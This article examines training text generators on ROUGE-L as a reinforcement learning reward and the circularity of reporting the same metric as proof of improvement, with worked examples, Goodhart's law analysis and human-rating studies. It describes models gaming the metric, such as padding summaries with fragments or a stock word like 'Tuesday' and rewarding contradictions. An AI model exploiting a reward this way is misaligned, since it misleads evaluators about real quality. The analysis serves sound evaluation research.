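# Training on ROUGE-L and reporting ROUGE: circular evaluation and the METEOR cross-check

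## ROUGE-L and how it becomes a training reward

Researchers usually use an automatic score to grade the text that programs produce when they summarise documents, translate speech or caption photographs. The score compares this output with a reference, which is a text for the same input that a person wrote or that the researchers trust for some other reason. Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a family of such scores, for summaries in 2004. One of them, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order.

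Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also used these scores in training. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that its outputs score higher, and the paper then often reports ROUGE as evidence that the model improved. Part of the gain may come from changes that raise the score without improving the text, so researchers often add a second score, METEOR, which also credits matching stems and synonyms. How strongly a higher METEOR score supports the claim of improvement depends on what ROUGE-L counts and how training uses that count.

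### Scoring text against a reference

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem because only one answer is right, but a news article has many acceptable summaries. No single objective number gives the value of any of them, as Gehrmann points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025). People can grade the outputs, but that is slow and expensive, and researchers want a grade after every change to a model. They can instead compare the outputs with a fixed set of references, which costs almost nothing.

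This makes ROUGE a measurable proxy for text quality, and the case for using it rests on its correlation with human judgments. In *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence* (2004), Lin and Och applied ROUGE-L to the output of eight machine translation systems on 919 segments of text. They found that it correlated well with human grades for adequacy (whether the translation carries the meaning) and fluency. The outputs came from a 2003 evaluation, before ROUGE-L appeared, so nobody could have tuned those systems to it. The correlation therefore doesn't show how well ROUGE-L tracks quality in a system trained to raise it.

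The score nevertheless became widely used. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, counted 2,834 papers that report ROUGE results. The practice continues. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (2026) describes a competition that grades summaries of recorded health conversations by ROUGE-L.

Two quantities go into the score. Precision is the share of the output's words that match the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the output matches. Either one alone is easy to satisfy, since a single well-chosen word has perfect precision and a long enough ramble will cover most of the reference, so ROUGE-L combines them. It defines a match through the longest common subsequence, or LCS: the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference $X$ of $m$ words and an output $Y$ of $n$ words,

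$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets the balance between precision and recall, with values above 1 favouring recall. At $\beta = 1$ the formula gives the F1 score, which simplifies to $2\,\mathrm{LCS}(X,Y)/(m+n)$. The score runs from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when they are identical. When there are several references, Lin and Och use the best match.

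A program finds the length of the LCS by filling in a table with a row for each reference word and a column for each output word. Each cell holds the LCS length for the two texts up to that point. If the two words are the same, the cell takes the value diagonally above and to the left, plus one. Otherwise, it takes the larger of the values directly above and directly to the left. The last cell holds the LCS length for the full texts.

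Take as the reference "the doctor examined the sick patients". Candidate A paraphrases it, and candidate B contradicts it with one added word.

| Output | Words | LCS | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L F1 | F1 with stemming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the physician examined the ill patient" | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B: "the doctor never examined the sick patients" | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

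For A, the common subsequence is "the", "examined", "the". ROUGE-L compares words as strings of letters, so "physician" and "ill" don't match, and neither does "patient" without stemming. For B, the common subsequence is the entire reference, and "never" lowers the score only by adding one unmatched word in seven. Anyone who wanted to know what happened to the patients would rank A above B, the reverse of ROUGE-L's ranking. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a similar case, in which a factually correct candidate scores lower because it uses synonyms.

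ROUGE-L responds to word order, as Lin and Och intended. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the output "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" only 0.50. BLEU, a translation score that counts short runs of consecutive matching words, scores both outputs the same when it counts only single words and pairs. ROUGE-L's sensitivity is crude, though. "The gunman police killed" also scores 0.50, because the LCS can include "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

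The original ROUGE program has an optional Porter stemmer, a set of rules that strips English word endings. With stemming on, "patients" and "patient" count as the same word, so A's score rises to 0.67, while B's doesn't change. Stemming doesn't match "physician" or "ill" with their synonyms, because the stems are different.

Stemming can change a ROUGE-L score by more than the gap between leading models. Grusky tested different settings on a simple summariser that copies the first three sentences of a news article. Stemming alone added 1.31 points of ROUGE-L on the 100-point scale that papers use, while the average difference between the five best models on the same data was 0.53. Leaving out the sentence boundaries lowered the score by 11.17 points. Some software packages offer a variant called ROUGE-Lsum, which takes sentence boundaries into account in texts of several sentences. Grusky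 suspects that about half of published scores include stemming, and only 5 percent of the papers list their settings. ROUGE-L scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a claim of improvement is most reliable when the same code scored the model before and after training.

### Why researchers wanted to train on the score

The standard way to train a text generator makes no use of ROUGE. The model receives the input $x$ and the opening words of the reference $y^*$, and training raises the probability that the model gives to the reference's next word. Over the whole reference, training minimises

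$$L_{ml} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \ldots, y^*_{t-1}, x).$$

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) gives two reasons why a model with a low loss of this kind may still have a mediocre ROUGE score. One is that the loss accepts only one wording. If the reference has "doctor" after "the", only the probability of "doctor" counts, and probability on "physician" is wasted as much as probability on "giraffe". ROUGE is somewhat more flexible because it credits matching words even when other words come between them.

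The other reason is exposure bias, a term from Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues' *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). During supervised training the model continues from the reference's words, but in use it has no reference and continues from its own output. If it starts with "the physician", it has to continue from an opening that supervised training on this example didn't cover, because the reference starts with "the doctor". One odd choice makes the next more likely, so errors accumulate over a summary.

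An earlier remedy mixed some of the model's own words into the training input but kept the reference's next word as the target. Ranzato and colleagues show how this goes wrong. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the target is still the reference's fifth word, "walk", so training pushes the model to repeat it. This happens because each position is judged separately, and scoring the finished text instead avoids it.

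ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR are such scores. Gehrmann observes that evaluation metrics were natural candidates for the reward, the number that a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a model to increase, because they were designed as proxies for human judgment. Ranzato and colleagues chose BLEU and ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, for the more practical reason that they would use those metrics at test time.

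Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters using the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if the parameters shifted slightly. The length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) has no useful slope because it is a whole number that jumps when a word changes and otherwise stays the same. Ranzato and colleagues avoided this problem with REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE changes the probabilities of the outputs that the model samples in proportion to their reward, so it needs the reward's value but not its slope.

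Reinforcement learning needs outputs worth rewarding. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{120}$ possible thirty-word texts, and a model that starts from random settings would almost never produce a good one. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started with a model already trained by supervised learning and gradually introduced the reward. Later work has mostly kept this order, so papers can compare the final model with its supervised baseline, the same model before or without reinforcement learning.

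### One training step

The method that Paulus and colleagues used for summaries comes from Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. For each input the model produces two texts. One is a sample $y^s$, which the model builds by drawing each word at random according to its current probabilities. The other is a baseline output $\hat{y}$, built by taking the most probable word at every position. The training code scores both against the reference with a reward function $r$, here ROUGE-L, and minimises

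$$L_{rl} = \bigl(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\bigr) \sum_{t} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \ldots, y^s_{t-1}, x).$$

If the sample scores higher than the baseline output, the bracket is negative, so minimizing the loss makes the sample more probable. The sample becomes less probable if it scores lower, and equal scores produce no update from this loss.

The baseline output reduces noise. ROUGE-L is never negative, so the raw reward would push up every sample that shares a word with the reference, though it would push bad samples up less than good ones. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sample leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, and it can make individual updates much steadier. Other methods train a second network to predict the reward. Rennie and colleagues instead used the score of the text that the model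 would currently give a user, which requires one extra pass through the model, and they called the method "self-critical" for this reason. A sample then counts as good only if it scores higher than that text.

Suppose the baseline output is candidate A, the paraphrase, and the sample is candidate B, the contradiction. The bracket is 0.50 − 0.92 = −0.42, so the step makes the contradiction more probable. Every word of B gets the same multiplier, even "never", the only word that lowered B's score. The reward is calculated without the source document, so the formula can't detect that B is false.

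Further training steps may remove the mistake. Once B has become the baseline output, a sample that reproduces the reference exactly scores 1.00, and the bracket is −0.08. But the incentive is weak, because removing the contradiction raises the reward by less than a fifth as much as replacing a correct paraphrase with the reference's own words did.

Paulus and colleagues were aware of the general danger. They warn that a model can raise a score like ROUGE without becoming more readable or relevant, and as a counterweight they also trained on a mixture of the two losses,

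$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma) L_{ml},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the share of each. The supervised term favours word sequences that are probable as language, which ROUGE does not measure.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was in common use by 2025 and 2026. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each input and uses the group's average reward in place of the baseline output's reward. It then adjusts each output's probability according to its advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$, which is how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. In a group made up of A, B and an exact copy of the reference, the average reward is 0.81, so GRPO still pushes up the probability of the contradiction, which scores 0.92.

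GRPO works with any reward that code can compute, and overlap scores are among the quickest to compute. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) used groups of eight outputs to train models that answer questions about recorded speech, and ROUGE-L was one of the rewards they tried. For dialogue summaries, *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) combined a ROUGE reward with one based on BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network's representations of their words.

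*LexLattice* (Rittikar and Ramanna, 2026) uses a close relative of GRPO to train a system that summarises European Union legislation by selecting paragraphs from it. For each law the system samples four selections and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three. The reward is the mean of the F1 scores for ROUGE-1 (single words), ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-Lsum. Rittikar and Ramanna call their earlier, supervised objective a proxy for the quality of the finished extract, and present the ROUGE reward as a way to optimise that quality directly. However, ROUGE is also a proxy for quality, and their main evidence that the system works is its ROUGE score.

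## Why reporting the training reward as the result is circular

Suppose a paper trains a model on ROUGE-L and reports that its ROUGE-L score went up on articles the model had not seen. This shows that the algorithm found changes that raise the score and carry over to new articles. That is a real result, because the optimisation can fail, as it did when Ranzato and colleagues tried plain REINFORCE without supervised training first.

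Papers usually also conclude that the model now writes better text. This follows only if a higher ROUGE-L score means better text among the outputs that training produces. The score can't support that assumption, because successful training on ROUGE-L raises the score whether or not the assumption is true. A model that switches from the correct paraphrase about the doctor to the contradiction raises its score from 0.50 to 0.92, and a paper that reports ROUGE-L would count this as progress. The argument is circular because it assumes that ROUGE-L measures quality in order to show that training on ROUGE-L improved quality. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference and say the metric has become "a function of itself".

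### What a held-out test set can detect

Researchers normally guard against inflated results by testing on inputs they kept out of training. This detects overfitting to the training examples, because a model that has memorised the references of its training articles scores higher on those articles than on new ones.

A model overfits to the proxy when it learns habits that the scoring rule rewards but that don't improve the text. Because the same rule grades the test outputs, these habits raise the test score too, and no gap appears between training and test scores. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, teaching material on reinforcement learning from human feedback, calls this over-optimization to distinguish it from ordinary overfitting.

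Training on ROUGE-L can lead a model to add extra words to its summaries. A 10-word summary that shares a 3-word subsequence with a 10-word reference has a ROUGE-L F1 of 6/20 = 0.30. If the model adds one word at the end, the score rises to 8/21 = 0.38 when the word extends the match and falls to 6/21 = 0.29 when it doesn't. On average, the extra word raises the score if it has more than a 15 percent chance of extending the match. In general, that chance must be more than half the current score.

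Suppose the references come from a news agency and each ends with a weekday, with Monday to Friday equally common. A model that can't work out the day from the article can still raise its average score by about half a point on the 100-point scale by ending every summary with "Tuesday", even though four in five summaries then name the wrong day. The test articles come from the same agency, so the test score rises as much as the training score did.

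Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that overfitting can count as a proxy problem, in which the score on a finite set of examples stands in for performance on all examples. More data reduces that problem but doesn't fix "Tuesday", because the fault is in the rule, and the same rule applies to every additional article.

### How much of the gain is real

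A simple model puts numbers on the inflation. Write

$$M = Q + e,$$

where $M$ is the metric, $Q$ is the quality of the text and $e$ is whatever the metric rewards apart from quality. Gao and colleagues analyse this model for rewards that a neural network has learned, but nothing in it depends on where the metric comes from. All three quantities vary across the outputs that a model might produce for one input, and it is convenient to measure each from its average.

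Suppose a metric score is $M = Q + e$, where $Q$ is the quality of the text and $e$ is the metric's error, and that $Q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. $M$ then has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so if we keep the output with the highest $M$ out of 20, its $M$ is on average 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 above the mean. $Q$ and $e$ vary equally, so each accounts for half of this gain, or 1.32. The text has improved, but the gain in $M$ is twice the gain in quality.

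For other variances, the expected quality of an output with score $m$ is

$$E[Q \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\, m = \rho^2 m,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $M$ and $Q$. The table applies this to the best of 20 outputs, with the variance of $Q$ kept at 1.

| Correlation of M with Q | Variance of e | Rise in M | Rise in Q | Real share of the gain |
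|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.23 | 2.07 | 1.68 | 81% |
| 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.73 | 0.93 | 25% |
| 0.30 | 10.1 | 6.22 | 0.56 | 9% |

A worse metric shows a larger gain when it is used as the training reward, because noisier scores include more high values to select from. A large rise in the training reward is therefore not evidence that the reward was good.

Which row applies to ROUGE depends on whether it is used to compare systems or individual summaries. Its reputation rests on comparisons between systems, where averaging over many summaries cancels much of $e$, but reinforcement learning compares individual outputs for the same input. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, a 2019 paper on learned rewards, tested ROUGE at this level against human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles and found that it could hardly pick out the summaries that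 people liked. This suggests that the lower rows apply in reinforcement learning.

The even split also depends on $Q$ and $e$ being independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If $c$ is the covariance of $Q$ and $e$, the real share becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)+2c}.$$

With both variances at 1, the share stays at one half for any $c$ above −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than the error does, which keeps the share positive. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. If $e$ has variance 4 and $c$ is −1.5, meaning that habits that raise the score tend to damage the text, the best of 20 outputs again shows a rise of 2.64 in $M$, but $Q$ falls by 0.66. Someone who sees only $M$ can't tell this case from the one in which quality rose by 1.32.

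### From picking one of 20 to training

Picking the best of 20 outputs by ROUGE requires the reference, so a deployed system can't do it. Reinforcement learning uses the references during training to change the model's probabilities, and only what the model has learned carries over to the test articles. This splits $e$ into two parts. One part is luck, as when a sample happens to use the reference's synonym for "doctor". A held-out test removes this part because it doesn't transfer to new articles. The other part comes from learned habits, such as writing "Tuesday", which do transfer and so remain in the reported score.

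Training can also move much further from the starting model than picking the best of 20 samples can. A common measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the output probabilities of two models. Picking the best of $n$ samples gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 2 nats for $n = 20$. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Reaching 10 nats by selection would require picking the best of about 60,000 samples.

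Distance alone is a poor guide, though. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), human judges gave similar ratings to outputs from selection and from reinforcement learning when the two had reached the same average reward, even though the reinforcement-learned model had moved further. Gao and colleagues also found that the two methods look much more alike at equal reward. Selection is therefore a reasonable stand-in for training, as long as the two are compared at the same reward.

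A more important failure of the simple model is its prediction that quality keeps rising with the score. With independent normal noise, the best of 60,000 outputs would have an $M$ of about 6 and a $Q$ of about 3. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction using a large neural network in place of human judges. They trained smaller networks to imitate its judgments, then optimised a language model against one of the small networks. The large network's score rose at first and then fell, while the small network's score kept rising. More than half the gain can therefore be spurious.

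Selecting summaries by ROUGE seems to go wrong sooner than selecting them by a learned reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested both methods by taking the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 candidate summaries. Human judges rated the summaries selected by ROUGE lower, and those ratings fell much faster as the number of candidates grew.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi trace the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin and credit its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Lin and Och found such a regularity between ROUGE-L and human grades, which are correlated, and training on ROUGE-L uses that correlation for control.

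*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in listing four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which matter most here. Regressional Goodhart, which the $M = Q + e$ model describes, occurs whenever proxy and goal correlate imperfectly, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In principle, anyone who knows the variances can correct for it by discounting the score, but researchers who report ROUGE don't know them.

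Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old correlation between score and quality no longer exists, so applying a discount estimated from ordinary outputs doesn't help. Gao and colleagues blame extremal Goodhart for most of the decline they saw.

How badly a metric fails among the top-scoring options depends on how often it makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors the correlation between metric and goal among these options shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are much more common than very large differences in quality, that correlation can become negative, and further optimisation does harm. For such errors, they estimate that even a metric with an overall correlation of 0.9 is unsafe for selecting anything narrower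 than the top 49 percent. By the same rule, picking the best 1 in 20 would need a correlation of about 0.999. ROUGE-L can't exceed 1, so results about unlimited scores don't apply to it literally. But the contradiction that scores 0.92 suggests that training could still reach bad texts with very high scores.

### Checkpoint selection and unequal baselines

A metric can shape a result without being the reward. During training, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores best on a validation set. They choose settings such as the learning rate the same way. Ranzato and colleagues did both and then reported the score on a separate test set. This standard practice prevents overfitting to the test examples, but each choice still selects on $M$ and therefore on $e$.

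Checkpoints of one model differ less than random samples do, so the effect is smaller, though not always negligible. Suppose that quality and the transferable part of $e$ each have a standard deviation of 0.2 ROUGE points across 20 checkpoints. Choosing the best checkpoint then adds 0.53 points, half of them spurious. The average gap between the five best summarisers in Grusky's comparison was also 0.53 points. Much of this bias cancels out of the comparison if researchers give the supervised baseline the same number of tries, but not if they tune the new method over 20 settings and use the baseline as is.

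The baseline can also be at a disadvantage because it never trained on the metric. Ranzato and colleagues showed how much this matters in a headline-writing experiment by training one model on ROUGE-2 and another on BLEU, then scoring both models on both metrics.

| Training | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| Reward: ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| Reward: BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |

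The model trained on ROUGE-2 has the best ROUGE-2 score of the three, 3.21 points above the supervised baseline, so reporting only that metric would make the training look like a clear success. But the same model has the worst BLEU score of the three, 2.36 points below the baseline. One possible reason is that Ranzato and colleagues used a recall-only version of ROUGE-2, which doesn't penalize extra words, while BLEU measures precision.

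The last row gives a fairer estimate because the model trained on BLEU, not ROUGE-2, and its ROUGE-2 score still rose by about 2.1 points. The remaining 1.1 points, about a third of the headline gain, appeared only when the model trained on the reported metric. Even the 2.1 points may not all reflect better quality, since BLEU and ROUGE-2 both count matching word sequences.

Comparing two algorithms that both train on ROUGE avoids this problem. Both had the same access to the metric, so the one that scores higher is better at optimising it, though it may not write better text.

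### The case for training on the reported metric

Ranzato and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the same table, which they thought showed the importance of optimising for the metric used at test time. If researchers are going to judge a model by ROUGE, training it to predict the next word of a reference prepares it for a different task, and training on ROUGE removes the mismatch. Machine translation researchers had worked this way for years. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit, 2008) describes a procedure that adjusts the weights of a translation system to optimise the evaluation score directly. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which presents a fast way to compute BLEU on graphics processors during training, still uses this argument to justify BLEU as a reward.

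The argument is sound when the metric is the goal. For a team that enters a competition ranked by ROUGE-L, $e$ is zero by definition, because only the score decides who wins. Math problems with known answers come close to this. As Gehrmann notes, rewards in that field largely depend on whether the model's answer matches the verified one, and a correct final answer is most of what the user wanted.

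Reporting ROUGE after training on it fails to support a claim about the text itself. Training on ROUGE aligns the training objective with the test score, but that score can still differ from what readers want. It also makes the test less informative, because ROUGE has now directly shaped the model's outputs, which it had not done when the model trained only on next-word prediction.

The argument also combines two separable benefits. One is that the model learns from its own outputs, which addresses exposure bias. Any reward that grades a finished text brings this benefit, so it justifies training on whole texts but not reporting the same score afterwards. The BLEU-trained model had this benefit without training on ROUGE, and it gained 2.1 points in ROUGE-2. Gehrmann wants researchers who work on rewards and those who work on metrics to share their methods, but concludes that rewards and metrics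 should not replace each other.

### InternReviewer

The same overlap between reward and test occurs with learned scorers. Su, Guo and colleagues (*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, 2026) trained one model to write peer reviews of scientific papers and another to write authors' rebuttals. The reward is the sum of a score from POLAR-7B, a neural network that rates how closely an output resembles a human-written reference, and three rule-based scores for format, number of search steps, and citations. All four are also among the test metrics.

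Su and colleagues chose POLAR partly because overlap scores miss synonyms and can reward a text that contradicts its reference, and because they consider language models that act as judges too variable. POLAR's developers also designed it for reinforcement learning and showed that it can improve models in that role. These are good reasons to use POLAR as a reward, but they don't make it an independent test. To their credit, Su and colleagues added a second scorer, Qwen3-Reranker, which was not part of the reward, and asked people to choose between each system's text and a human-written one.

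| Task and system | POLAR (in the reward) | Reranker (not in the reward) | Share of wins against human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: InternReviewer | −0.91 | 0.903 | 0.85 |
| Reviews: GPT-5.2 | −2.05 | 0.948 | 0.90 |
| Reviews: starting model | −2.36 | 0.795 | 0.80 |
| Rebuttals: InternAdvocate | −0.84 | 0.911 | 0.80 |
| Rebuttals: GPT-5.2 | −1.66 | 0.931 | 0.55 |
| Rebuttals: starting model | −2.16 | 0.861 | 0.70 |

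On reviews, InternReviewer scores well above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on POLAR, but the reranker and the human readers both rank GPT-5.2 first. Su and colleagues treat the reranker's result as a partial exception and give more weight to POLAR as the "more task-aligned" metric. But InternReviewer was trained on POLAR and GPT-5.2 was not, so we would expect InternReviewer to lead on POLAR even if the two wrote equally good reviews. The difference between their human win rates, 0.85 and 0.90, is small. All the win rates are multiples of 0.05, which would be consistent with 20 comparisons per system. If so, the difference is a single comparison.

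The rule-based metrics have the same problem to different degrees. The search metric gives full marks for an interaction of four to six steps and penalises any other length. InternReviewer, which was trained on this rule, scores a perfect 1.00, while GPT-5.2, which tends to search more, scores −0.55. This gap is weak evidence about which model writes better reviews. The hallucination metric is closer to a real goal because it checks every cited paper against the log of search results. But it also penalises real papers that the model cites from memory, so part of the improvement from −0.82 to 0.86 may come from citing only what the search returned.

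On rebuttals, the human readers and POLAR both rated InternAdvocate best, while the reranker wrongly rated GPT-5.2 higher. The readers also preferred both trained models to their starting model, so the training seems to have improved the text. ROUGE-L, which was not in the reward, fell from 0.140 to 0.135 on reviews and from 0.177 to 0.161 on rebuttals.

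## What human readers found in models trained on overlap scores

Several research groups have trained a model on an overlap score and then asked people to rate its outputs. The results range from a collapse in readability to a clear improvement. Most of these studies date from 2017 to 2020 and used models small and weak by current standards, but one from 2025 used modern language models.

### Higher ROUGE-L, less readable summaries

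Paulus and colleagues trained a summariser on 287,113 CNN and Daily Mail articles, using the articles' bullet-point highlights as references. They then continued training their best supervised model, once on the ROUGE-L reward alone, with the self-critical loss, and once on a mixture of that loss and the supervised loss.

They then picked 100 test articles at random and recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater saw the article, the reference and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which summary was which. Five people scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it is) and relevance (how well it captures the important parts of the article).

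| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Of the three models, the one with the highest ROUGE-L score received the lowest ratings on both questions, so a paper that reported only ROUGE-L would have ranked it first.

The most common fault in the reward-only summaries was a run of short, unfinished sentences near the end. Paulus and colleagues give an example about the racing driver Jenson Button. The reward-only summary opens with two sound sentences taken almost word for word from the article, but it ends with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has", "In 11 races" and the single words "In" and "And". Its ROUGE-1 score is 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's.

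The fragments raise the score because many of their words occur in the reference. According to one reference sentence, Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of his team-mate Nico Rosberg at every race that season. The reward-only summary attributes this to Button, who never started the race, and splits it into two fragments. Even so, eight of the ten words in those fragments match the reference sentence in the right order. The next 14 words add five more matches: "Lewis", "Hamilton", "races" (with stemming), "in" and "and". At a score of about 48, extra words raise the score if more than 24 percent of them match. Here 36 percent do, so the 14 words raise the summary's ROUGE-1 from about 48 to 50.

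The training reward was ROUGE-L, which is supposed to require matching word order, but short sentences weaken that requirement. When the ROUGE program uses sentence boundaries, it compares each reference sentence with every output sentence separately and counts each reference word matched in any of these comparisons. A one-word sentence such as "And" can then match wherever it appears in the summary. Paulus and colleagues probably used this version, since the reward-only model's ROUGE-L score is nearly as high as its ROUGE-1 score of 41.16. They also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

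The mixed model shows that a ROUGE gain is not always spurious. It scored 1.41 ROUGE-L points higher than the supervised model, and raters scored it 0.28 higher for readability and 0.31 higher for relevance. The supervised loss penalises a sentence that stops at "has", because such a sentence is improbable as language, and this discourages the model from gaining overlap by cutting sentences short. However, the rating gains are small and come without margins of error. The raters also didn't score accuracy separately. In the Button example, the mixed model's summary mentions "the 11 races in Bahrain", although there was only one.

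### When the mixture fails

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) used the same news data but a different network. They compared ROUGE-L alone as the reward with combinations of ROUGE-L and two question-answering scores. For these scores, one program turns each name in the article into a question by blanking it out, and a second program tries to fill the blank by reading only the summary. One score measures how well the second program's answers overlap with the correct ones, and the other, QA confidence, is the probability that program gives to the correct answer.

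Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 test articles.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 | QA confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised baseline) | 37.44 | 17.78 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 16.30 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and QA, equal weights | 38.33 | 18.06 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and QA, learned weights | 37.94 | 17.81 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

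Training on ROUGE-L produced the largest ROUGE-L gain in the table, 4.16 points, and cut readability from 7.07 to 2.14. The summaries often began reasonably and then drifted into meaningless text. All the reward-trained models in this experiment used a mixed loss, so adding a supervised term does not guarantee readable output.

There were signs of trouble even without human raters. ROUGE-2 fell by about 1.5 points while ROUGE-L rose, as we would expect if the model had learned to include matching words without keeping them together in phrases. QA confidence also fell.

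Scialom and colleagues set the learned weights by fitting earlier human ratings of the summaries by Paulus and colleagues. This gave QA confidence a weight of 2.27 and ROUGE-L a weight of 0.86. The resulting model scored higher on QA confidence, but this evidence is circular because QA confidence was part of its reward. Its gain of 0.39 in human-rated relevance is not circular. Its readability was no better than the baseline's. With equal weights, ROUGE-L had more influence and readability was about a point lower.

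### A case where the ROUGE gain was real

Le, Cerisara and Gardent (2020), in *Quality of syntactic implication of RL-based sentence summarization*, found a much better result on a shorter task, in which models read a news sentence of about 31 words and wrote a headline of about eight. One model trained on a mixture of the supervised loss and a ROUGE reward. Others trained only by supervised learning but also received each input word's part of speech or its grammatical relation to another word. Three annotators scored 50 outputs per model from 0 to 5.

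| Model | ROUGE-L | Relevance | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 26.02 | 2.13 | 2.47 |
| Supervised, with parts of speech | 28.80 | 3.26 | 4.19 |
| Supervised, with grammatical relations | 28.73 | 3.17 | 4.20 |
| Mixture with ROUGE reward | 28.54 | 3.23 | 4.26 |

Three models reached nearly the same ROUGE-L score, but only one had trained on ROUGE. If training on ROUGE had inflated that model's score, people should have rated it below the other two. The ratings are almost the same, with margins of error of about 0.2, so any inflation was too small to detect with 50 examples.

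The baseline was weak, which probably helps explain the result. The best published system on this dataset had a ROUGE-L score of 34.46, more than eight points above the baseline. The baseline often repeated itself, as in "ericsson to sell its its to sell its", and symbols made up 11.3 percent of its output, compared with 4 percent in the references. Correcting such faults improves both the text and its overlap with the reference. An eight-word headline also leaves little room for fragments at the end.

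Even here the supervised loss was necessary. Le and colleagues gradually increased the reward's share of the loss to 0.82. When they let it rise to 1, the model lost what it had learned from supervised training and its output degenerated.

### How ROUGE loses track of quality

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that ROUGE selected worse summaries than a reward model trained on human judgments. It also measured how often ROUGE picks the summary that people prefer when one model has written both. When both summaries came from a supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters, ROUGE matched the human labelers' preference 57 percent of the time. When both came from a model of the same size trained on human feedback, it matched 50 percent of the time, which is chance level. Some of this drop may be because the second set of pairs was harder to judge, since the labelers' agreement with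 one another also fell, from 71 to 60 percent. But the reward model still matched the labelers' preference 62 percent of the time on those pairs, so their preferences were still partly predictable.

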